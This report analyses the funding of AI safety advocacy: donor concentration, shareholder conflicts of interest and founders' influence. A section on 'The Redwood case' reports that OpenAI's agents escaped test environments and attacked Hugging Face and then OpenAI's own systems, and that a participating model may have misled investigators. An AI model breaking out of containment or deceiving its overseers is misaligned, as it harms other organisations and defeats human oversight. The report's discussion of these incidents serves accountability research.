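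The letters are good evidence of power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, because White wanted a different plan and gave way to keep the grant. They are weaker evidence of capture as this report uses the word, because equal schooling served the NAACP's stated purpose and the organisation kept lobbying Congress about lynching, though with fewer resources. Perhaps $30,000 is too little to explain a 25-year campaign that the NAACP's lawyers continued long after the money ran out, or perhaps an organisation with no other large donor will change its plans for a small sum. Francis found that nobody had given the NAACP $1,000 or more before the Garland Fund did, so the second reading is plausible for 1930, even if it is not for 1954.

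AI safety groups rarely publish their letters to funders, so nobody can yet write a comparable history of them. The conditions that are public mostly concern subject matter and conduct. The company that runs Tallinn's fund says it does not want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher, citing public statements it found objectionable. A donor may reasonably refuse to pay for statements it finds abhorrent. But "inflame" is vague, so a group planning an angry advertisement about an AI company has to guess whether the ad would count.

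### Caution before a renewal

Guesses about what a funder wants can change a group's behaviour even when the funder has done nothing, as with the think tank whose staff never proposed a project on hiring software. The funder never hears about the idea, so it can't tell the staff if they guessed wrong.

Suppose a group with an annual budget of $5 million is considering a controversial demand, and its director believes that making it would raise the chance of losing the main grant by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is the budget, multiplied by the funder's share of it, multiplied by the added risk:

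- If the funder supplies 70% of the budget, the loss is $5 million × 0.70 × 0.10 = $350,000.
- If the funder supplies 30%, the loss is $5 million × 0.30 × 0.10 = $150,000.

If the director thinks the demand is worth $250,000 to the cause, the first group stays quiet and the second speaks up, even though both have the same beliefs and equally tolerant funders. The averages also understate the difference, because a group that loses 30% of its income lays people off, while one that loses 70% may close.

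A second donor protects a group less if it is likely to leave when the first does. Suppose that if the 30% funder left, there would be a 50% chance that another donor, who supplies 40%, would leave too. The expected loss would rise to $5 million × (0.30 + 0.20) × 0.10 = $250,000. Donors who share advisers or treat each other's decisions as a signal of quality therefore protect a group less than their number suggests.

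There is little direct evidence of this kind of caution, since it consists of things people decided not to say. The best-known testimony comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he says that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. According to Habryka, a project then had to be *obviously* low in risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If he is right, applicants had to guess what the staff would approve, and the staff based those decisions on their own guesses about what Moskovitz would accept.

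The podcast's hosts call it one-sided, and Habryka is a disappointed grantee. Moskovitz has said publicly that "PR risk" is too narrow a description of his concerns, which also include limited energy, attention and political influence. He accepted Habryka's report of a chilling effect but said he had not intended one. He has also continued to fund Habryka's work. Manifund lists him among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a grant-making platform that Habryka announced in July 2026. His support for a critic is evidence against simple retaliation, but it does not show whether less prominent grantees feel equally free to speak.

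### Careers and new organisations

Helping decide who will work in the field is the slowest way donors steer it. The student in the earlier example, whose reading group a donor paid for, might next get a grant for a research placement or a year of retraining, then a job at an organisation the same donor supports.

Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the path into AI safety work. Its grantee BlueDot Impact had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025, some of whom now work at the United Nations, the British government's AI safety institute and the major AI companies. MATS, a research training programme that Coefficient also supports, says 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career grants over to BlueDot, which gives up to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or the prevention of biological threats. BlueDot decides on these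 grants, but Coefficient had given it $25.6 million the year before.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that experts at the organisations it funds could later work for regulators. He meant this as a benefit, and it may well be one, because governments have had trouble keeping such staff. These experts can also bring a donor's early judgement about which risks matter into a public agency years later, without anyone lobbying for it.

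Donors also extend their reach by funding new organisations. One of Coefficient's grantees, Redwood Research, studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to escape it. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, and the following July OpenAI brought it in to help analyse an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Berger says that such expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

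Since September 2026 Coefficient has also sought founders through a programme called Project Tailwind. The programme lists organisations Coefficient would like to exist, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million at different stages, and automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. This resembles the Garland Fund's decision in 1929 to design its own projects, except that a new founder has no earlier programme for the donor to displace. The new group will probably believe in its mission from the start, so Project Tailwind is unlikely to capture anyone. It could still change the field more than any condition on an existing grant.

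### How concentrated the money is

Manifund has compiled the most complete recent funding figures, updated on 1 November 2026. Many of them are estimates. They cover all of AI safety, including technical research, and no comparable breakdown exists for advocacy alone. The shares below are calculated from Manifund's totals.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Share | Expected 2026 ($ million) | Share |
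|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 1,000 | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 250 | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 200 | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 100 | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | 100 | 5.4% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 64 | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 45 | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 2.6% | 40 | 2.2% |
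| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 20 | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 11 | 0.6% |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | – | 10 | 0.5% |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 8 | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1.2 | 0.2% | 4 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **566** | | **1,852** | |

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each participant's percentage share. A single funder would score 10,000, and ten equal funders would score 1,000. AI safety funding scores about 5,410 for 2025 and is expected to fall to about 3,300 for 2026, roughly the scores for two and three equal funders respectively. Both are well above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines.

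Much of the fall depends on $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI grants by November. Without that money, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62% and the index about 4,160. Coefficient's $1 billion is allocated to catastrophic risks in general, so some of it may go to risks other than AI. Similarly, $85 million of its 2025 figure comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks broadly, and excluding that amount lowers Coefficient's share for the year from 72% to 67%.

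The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which makes grants of its own, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture much, which is probably right about the total, but they matter more for whether funders are independent of each other. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended. A group that received grants from both Coefficient and that round might think its two funders were unrelated, even though Coefficient's main donor supplied almost half of the round's money. If Coefficient's total does not already include that $29 million, adding it raises the share of the institutions and money linked to Moskovitz to about 56%.

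Other sources give much lower totals. *Longtermist Funders*, a machine-compiled wiki page, puts Coefficient's annual spending on AI safety at about $65 million, less than a sixth of Manifund's figure for 2025. The page probably reflects earlier years and a narrower definition. Counts based on public grant databases are also incomplete. Coefficient's database omitted a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The Long-Term Future Fund's database lacked about 123 grants worth $4.9 million. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to their donors so that it can support confidential projects, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The wiki's estimate of Coefficient's share, about 55%, is much closer to the figures above than its dollar estimate is, so estimates of how far one funder dominates seem more robust than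 estimates of total funding.

An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in many new donors. Most of the growth in 2026 therefore came from people who had already decided what was important to them.

### When a donor leaves

Two withdrawals of funding tested how much the field depended on a few donors. The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and up to $1 billion, that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Nine months later, in November, FTX collapsed and the fund's staff resigned together. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the staff wrote of "many committed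 grants" the fund would probably be unable to honour. Some grantees had presumably hired people or signed leases relying on those promises.

The grantees did nothing to cause this loss, so caution could not have protected them. But it made the surviving groups more dependent on their remaining donors. Suppose a group gets 45% of its money from one large donor, 45% from another and 10% from the public. If the second donor goes bankrupt, the first donor's share of the remaining budget rises to 82%, even though it gives no more than before. Offending that donor now puts 82% of the group's budget at risk, up from 45%.

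In 2024, Good Ventures made a smaller and more selective withdrawal, announcing that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one area. It said that rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin" and that it wanted to concentrate on work its leaders believed in and had time for. It added that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

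The announcement did not name the areas. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, an account from the research group Rethink Priorities, says two of them were farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects, and wild animals. The writer also suspected that the decision had cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for research on whether AI systems could be sentient, a subject usually called digital minds. Open Philanthropy confirmed that its staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund the subject. Another foundation agreed to support the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure replacement funding.

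Most of this had little to do with AI policy, but Good Ventures was also reluctant to fund some conservative groups that might have done useful work on it. Coefficient Giving still gave these groups as an example of a poor fit in October 2025. That same month, Good Ventures became open to research on digital minds and, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. The change came too late for any group that had already closed. The whole episode concerned less than a twentieth of Good Ventures' giving, but the funding could be most of the budget of a specialist organisation in one of the abandoned areas.

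### The funders' defence

Coefficient's first answer to its critics is that it supported AI safety when hardly anyone else would. Berger told Smith that the subject had seemed "a lot weirder" ten years earlier, and that a low probability of an enormous effect on the future justified the attention. He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack both majority support among voters and paying customers. He was somewhat sceptical when he joined to work on global health, but now thinks the early support looks prescient.

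This is a strong defence of the funding. AI agents have since broken out of their test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, and the companies involved have turned to experts whom these donors had paid for years. But it does not address the complaint about steering. Francis argues that funders gain most influence when an organisation is young and other donors are scarce. If Coefficient was almost the only funder in the field's early years, its choices mattered more then than they would have among many funders.

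The second answer is that Coefficient wants other donors to fund the field. It says that it and Good Ventures provide a large share of the field's funding and that other donors could correct its blind spots. It cites its own slowness to see that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, when the Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work. Coefficient has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar, and many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to one research organisation from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. The range of funders is encouraging, although how much each gave also matters.

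These efforts are real, and a funder bent on control would have little reason to make them. But Coefficient Giving also advises more than 20 of the other donors, and offers to assemble lists of grants to suit each one's interests. If those donors follow its advice, a grantee gets money from more sources but must still persuade Coefficient Giving's staff. A donor that does its own research, as the Tactical Opportunities Fund did, adds an independent judgment that an advised donor may not.

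This will matter more if donors have more money to give. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets, enough for roughly $40 billion of giving a year across all causes. He expects the two main channels for this money to be the OpenAI Foundation and Coefficient, which Anthropic's executives favour.

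## Donors with a stake in AI companies

Most of the new money that AI safety advocates hope for would come from shares in the companies they want regulated. Donors who hold such shares have a conflict of interest, meaning they are in a position that tends to bias people's judgement, whether or not it biases theirs. A judge who owns stock in a company must pass that company's case to a colleague, even if she would rule fairly. A conflict of interest is therefore much easier to establish than capture.

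Conflicts of interest arise in AI safety advocacy when groups take money from investors in AI labs, from labs or their foundations, or from lab employees who give from their own pay or shares. An investor can stop funding a group whose demands threaten the lab's share price. A lab can do the same, and can also refuse the group access to its models. One employee who gives $50,000 has no such leverage, but thousands of employees with savings in the same stock may all dislike the same demand.

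### Early investors

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, in a round it said Tallinn led. The other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and the Swiss non-profit now known as Macroscopic. All four are behind funders in the table above, and those funders supplied about 85% of the AI safety money it records for 2025. That share is an upper limit on the money from current Anthropic shareholders, because some of the investors may have sold their stakes.

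AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it. That addresses the most obvious motive, but they have not named the non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether it also pays for advocacy.

A donor who plans to give everything away still has a reason to care about an AI company's share price. Suppose a charitable fund's only assets are $1 billion of shares in an AI lab, and it spends a tenth of its assets each year. A law that cut the lab's value by a fifth would cost the fund $200 million and reduce its grants for the year from $100 million to $80 million. The fund's manager might sincerely conclude that the law would do less good than the lost grants would have done.

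Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argues that Anthropic would have raised the same money without him, and that he can give more when his investments do well. He also thinks his giving is most needed if AI advances quickly, which is when the shares should be worth most. But he admits that he hesitated to invest because it would signal approval, and that sympathetic investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. This matters because another investor could have replaced his money more easily than his reputation as someone worried about extinction.

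### Family and career ties

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, and he has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, once advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation had hired Jacob Trefethen, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, to lead its work on AI and disease.

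Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and relevant financial interests at least once a year. The legal team can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list. These rules are sensible for staff conflicts, such as when a grant officer's husband works for an applicant.

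The policy defines a conflict as one between an individual's private interests and official duties, so it doesn't cover the organisation's own interests. Coefficient seeks donors who can give more than $250,000 a year, and many of Anthropic's staff now can. Taking one employee off one grant would not change Coefficient's interest in staying on good terms with them. Berger says that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and lacks the personal stakes that others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also says he has no idea how much Anthropic's staff will give through Coefficient, because they are separate individuals. Coefficient could still hope for their money even if all of this is true.

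### Giving by Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which AsiaOne puts at $112 billion at the offering price. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to the company's filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). If they gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion a year from them, slightly more than Coefficient expected to give it in 2026.

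Anthropic also has about 5,300 employees, and it matches their gifts of equity with its own shares. Staff giving is therefore not entirely separate from company giving, even though employees pick the charities. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so their money had very little influence on what advocates demanded in 2026, except among groups that already hoped to receive some.

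Some of the money Anthropic employees give away will probably go to AI safety groups. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that the company's IPO will send billions to the movement. Torres may be right about the amount, but effective altruists also give heavily to malaria and animal welfare charities, which have no influence over AI bills.

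The conflict of interest is greatest for groups that check Anthropic's work. The company's February 2026 safety policy recommends that outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic check companies' safety claims. Karnofsky, who led the drafting, said soon afterwards that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits likely to do such reviews. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares might still depend on donations from people who do. If it keeps donated shares, it also has a financial interest itself.

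METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's capabilities, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

### Giving by labs and their foundations

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form because it is more flexible than a 501(c)(3) charity. The fund might make large donations to non-profits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers whom AI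 displaces.

Anthropic promises that none of the fund's Anthropic equity will pay for lobbying or political giving. The promise covers only the fund, and the company had already given $20 million of its own money to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI regulation. The promise also leaves open whether the fund could support a charity that does some lobbying.

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The foundation is also supposed to restrain the company. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said state attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety and security, and that it has a veto on those issues. If that agreement got in the way of a stock market listing,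 the same observer would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change it.

The foundation has both a duty and a financial reason to prevent accidents that would lower OpenAI's value. But its duty conflicts with its financial interest when a law would make AI safer and OpenAI less profitable. A group campaigning for such a law would be asking for money from a foundation whose wealth the law might reduce. Until the foundation publishes a list of its AI grants, outsiders cannot tell how it treats such applicants.

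### The Redwood case

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. Coefficient had granted Redwood $36 million the previous November for work on AI control and on models that fake good behaviour. The Next Web objected that a Coefficient grantee had helped produce the closest thing to an independent audit of a frontier lab's worst incident.

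For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate.

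OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account except the broad terms of the inquiry. It also commented on drafts, and the researchers changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Much of their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

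To their credit, the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relations with companies. They worried that their treatment of OpenAI might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and say this affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This pressure has nothing to do with Coefficient's grant, because an investigator without donors would also have needed OpenAI to grant access.

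The grant gave OpenAI no leverage over Redwood. If Coefficient's donors wanted to protect an investment, it was their investment in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so any resulting bias should have made the inquiry harsher on OpenAI. But the published account includes thanks to OpenAI for its openness. Greenblatt was also one of three investigators and, according to METR's copy of the account by Wijk and colleagues, a Redwood employee working under contract to METR. A similar inquiry at Anthropic would be a far better test of the donors' influence.

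The Next Web also argues that if outside scrutiny of AI comes to depend on money from AI shares, a fall in those shares would cut the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew. This is a forecast, since Coefficient's giving so far has come overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. The need might not grow if prices fell because AI had proved less capable than investors hoped, as there might be less to investigate. If prices fell because of a serious accident, the argument would hold, and a reserve of money outside AI stocks would be valuable.

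Berger argues that building safeguards for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy" because governments move more slowly. He also told Smith that "you don't necessarily want" the companies "regulating themselves". He is right that a fee from OpenAI would have been worse, and no government team did the job. But his defence, which explains why someone other than the labs should pay, leaves unexplained why that funder's main donors should have a history of investing in one of them. It also doesn't address what Coefficient would do if that lab were under investigation.

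### Does the money make advocates soft on labs?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The donor gains when the lab prospers.
2. The donor would therefore like advocates to demand less of the lab.
3. Advocates know or guess this, and depend on the donor enough to act on it.
4. They end up demanding less than they would have with a different donor.

The OpenAI Foundation and lab staff who keep their shares clearly gain from a higher share price. Moskovitz and Tuna have less to gain because they gave their stake to a non-profit, though the non-profit still benefits if the price rises.

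It is much less clear that donors want advocates to be lenient with AI companies, and Tallinn is the best counterexample. He had already invested in Anthropic when his Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter calling for a pause. Anthropic did not sign, and one of its co-founders said the company avoids petitions as a matter of policy, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. Tallinn has also given to MIRI, which a donor trying to protect his shares would not fund, because its main demand could stop much of Anthropic's work.

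Karnofsky's position fits the suspicion better. He argues for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down". People with no shares hold this view too, because measures that demand little of companies are easier to win. An Anthropic employee who gives according to this view would fund moderate groups without meaning to protect anyone.

Groups also differ in how much they depend on any one donor. A group with thousands of small donors from Anthropic could offend any one of them without losing much funding, unless they all gave through an adviser such as Coefficient. But a demand that seemed likely to halve Anthropic's value would alarm all of them.

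Legislation provides the best evidence on the last premise. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. Coefficient was the center's principal funder. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic refused to support the original version and asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. Lawmakers made that change and others. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

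A group with this kind of funding fought OpenAI openly and began by asking for more than Anthropic would accept, which counts against the idea that the money silences advocates. The case is less informative about favouritism, because the sponsors kept backing the bill after lawmakers had weakened it along lines Anthropic wanted. They may have been favouring Anthropic or only trying to get the bill passed, and one bill isn't enough evidence to tell which.

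Comparing a group's positions across many bills could help show whether it has become more moderate in general or is biased by its donors' Anthropic shares. A group that had become more moderate would soften its demands on every lab, while a biased group would drop demands that Anthropic opposes and keep those that only OpenAI opposes. Researchers could compare groups that receive money from Anthropic's investors or staff with similar groups that don't, before and after the staff shares become available in 2027.

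The more serious suspicion is that donors' stakes influence which groups get funded at all. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal is consistent with her explanation, since her group wants to halt the work that makes Anthropic valuable. But Coefficient may instead think a pause is unworkable or dislike street protest, as many people with no stake in AI companies do. Evidence that Coefficient funded equally confrontational campaigns against OpenAI would support Elmore's accusation. Transformer published the accusation even though it gets most of its money from Coefficient, so the funding has not prevented all criticism of the funder.

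Such funding could damage a group's credibility as well as bias its work. A commenter quoted in the same article warned that opponents could portray groups with this funding as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Legislators have no quick way to check that claim, so an honest group could lose the argument because of who paid for its research.

### Do safety rules favour the leading labs?

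Sacks and other critics accuse the leading labs of welcoming safety rules because the rules keep competitors out. As in other industries, a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A compulsory audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $5 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. Investors would then put less money into start-ups, and the large labs would face fewer rivals.

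This accusation and the claim that advocates are soft on labs can both be true only of rules that burden newcomers heavily and established labs very little. A duty to publish long safety reports could work that way if the big labs already write them, but a strict limit on the most powerful models would not, since the leading labs would have the most to lose.

Whether AI companies gain from regulation depends largely on who must comply. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million per model would have exempted most start-ups. OpenAI still opposed the state bill, although Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency a year earlier. Supporters of the AI industry also fund the super PAC network Leading the Future. Companies would have less reason to fight strict rules if they expected to gain from them, although expectations may differ between companies.

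Anthropic's motives are harder to infer from its conduct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it will let in outside evaluators even if other labs do not, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to improve AI. A lab that sincerely wanted to slow down and a lab that wanted to preserve its lead would both ask for a common rule, on the grounds that slowing alone would lose them customers.

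The details of a rule would help to tell these motives apart. If the government barred everyone from training models more capable than today's best, rivals could catch up, so a leading lab that backed this cap would be giving up part of its lead. If the government instead gave licences only to companies with several years of approved safety work, existing labs would qualify and new ones would be shut out. A lab's support for the licence but not the cap would be good evidence for Sacks's accusation, as would lobbying to extend expensive duties to small developers whose models pose little danger. Support for the cap, or for exempting those developers, would be evidence against it.

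## How founders set the message

Founders, not Anthropic's investors or the field's largest donors, wrote most of the demands that advocates now make of the labs, in some cases years before the large sums arrived.

A founder's early choices last because they shape who joins later. The first public demand attracts supporters who share it, and they object if the group drops it. The first employees interview the next ones. A group that begins by writing for researchers hires people who can do that, and may have nobody who can talk to a church or a union when it needs to. Founders who sit on the board can also appoint the director and approve the budget. American charity boards usually choose their own new members, so outsiders can't vote a founder off.

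The Future of Life Institute has had an unusually stable board. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of the organisation's tax filings, lists the same five people in 2014 and 2024, all of them founders: Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. Tegmark, a physicist, was president in both years, and by September 2026 Aguirre had replaced him.

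MIRI is a harder case because its purpose and audience both changed, though its founder, Yudkowsky, kept the authority to change them. He founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI and came to fear the technology only later. Transformer reports that MIRI's leaders spent decades treating persuasion of the general public as a distraction. But Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers, and in February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Soares spoke at the protest outside Anthropic the following month.

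The Center for AI Safety tried to reach a new audience by hiring an outsider, the former television producer John Sherman, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the language. Almost any charity would drop a spokesman who had talked about arson, so his departure doesn't necessarily show that a group of researchers was rejecting a populist.

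### Four organisations compared

| Organisation | Founder | Source of money | Main demand | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Tegmark, Tallinn and three others, 2014 | Mostly Buterin's 2021 gift | No superintelligence without scientific consensus on safety and public support | The general public, religious groups, politicians of left and right |
| Center for AI Safety | Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, 2022 | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Binding standards and independent audits | Scientists, company leaders, legislators |
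| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2000 | Individual donors, including Tallinn and Buterin | An international halt to the most dangerous AI development | Researchers at first, now policymakers and general readers |
| ControlAI | Andrea Miotti, 2023 | Private donors, including Tallinn | A prohibition on superintelligence | Legislators, first in Britain |

ControlAI is the most specialised of the four. Miotti had worked on policy at Conjecture, a London AI company. ControlAI's staff approach legislators one at a time, brief them and ask them to back a short public statement. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed it. The statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is much less than the ban ControlAI wants, because cautious backbenchers have to be willing to sign it.

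The three organisations that want superintelligence stopped have all received money from Tallinn, while the one that asks for standards and audits depends mainly on Coefficient. Donors may have shaped these positions, but at MIRI the influence first ran the other way, since Tallinn became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, so it makes little sense to separate the donor's influence from the founders' there. ControlAI's message could have come from its donors or its founders.

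### The Musk and Buterin gifts

Some advocates believe that an organisation with its own endowment can say things that one dependent on grants cannot. The Future of Life Institute is the natural test of this. It was small until a single gift made it rich, and less than two years later it called for a pause.

Elon Musk paid for the Future of Life Institute's first large project. He pledged $10 million in January 2015, which the institute used for what it describes as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave another $1.9 million over the years, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. The institute's income never exceeded $3.3 million in any year before 2021, and it received about $13.5 million in contributions from 2014 to 2020.

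The second gift came about by accident during the cryptocurrency boom. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, had sent Buterin a vast number of tokens without asking, so they could use his name in advertising. Malwa (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* that Buterin sold what he could, gave $50 million to GiveWell, and split the remaining tokens between an Indian medical relief fund and the Future of Life Institute. He expected the institute to get $10 million to $25 million for its half, because so few people were buying.

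The institute got far more. ProPublica's records for 2021 show $670.5 million in contributions, nearly all of which must be the tokens, and a $123.6 million loss on selling assets, so the gift brought in at most about $547 million. Buterin puts it at roughly $500 million, which is still 37 times what the institute had raised in its first seven years.

The Future of Life Institute then lost or gave away much of this money. Its *Statements of Financial Position* record a further investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022, which leaves just under $400 million of the $547 million. The institute gave away $372.7 million that year, including a $162.6 million grant that set up the Lightcone Foundation, which is unrelated to Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* dates this grant to 2025, but it must be older, because the foundation's 2022 filing, summarised by Siviq,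 already shows income of $163.3 million. Grantable's *Lightcone Foundation* lists Chita-Tegmark as treasurer and Tallinn as a director.

The Future of Life Institute now gets the money back in instalments. Its *Financial Statements* report that it received $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation in 2025 and that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue. Its own net assets at the end of that year would have covered about five weeks of spending. Because the founders sit on both boards, Lightcone would almost certainly not drop the institute over a controversial demand, even though few groups depend more heavily on a single funder on paper. In practice the money is an endowment, as the institute itself calls it.

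The institute's funding from Lightcone may not be permanent. Lightcone held $147.7 million at the end of 2022. An endowment of that size spending 5% a year would pay out about $7.4 million annually, a sixth of what the institute took from Lightcone in 2025.

### Money or prior conviction?

A group can call for a halt without an endowment on this scale. PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI all lack one, and each asks for at least as much as the Future of Life Institute did in 2023.

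The institute had also demanded a ban while it was poor, when it published a letter from AI and robotics researchers against offensive autonomous weapons in July 2015. The letter is relevant evidence, but its targets were armies, not the companies whose researchers attended the institute's conferences. The institute was milder towards those companies before the gift. In its 2015 letter on beneficial AI and the principles it produced at Asilomar in 2017, it did not ask anyone to stop.

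The institute's demands became harsher after Buterin's donation, but the technology had also changed. Buterin gave the tokens in May 2021. The pause letter appeared in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and called for a pause on training more powerful models. Publishing a letter costs very little, so the institute could have afforded this one in any year of its existence.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, whose principal funder was Open Philanthropy, published a statement that described a danger but proposed no remedy. The center may have been cautious about its next grant, or it may have wanted signatures from company leaders, who were unlikely to sign a demand that they stop work. Its Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 the following year, which suggests that concern about funding had not silenced the organisation.

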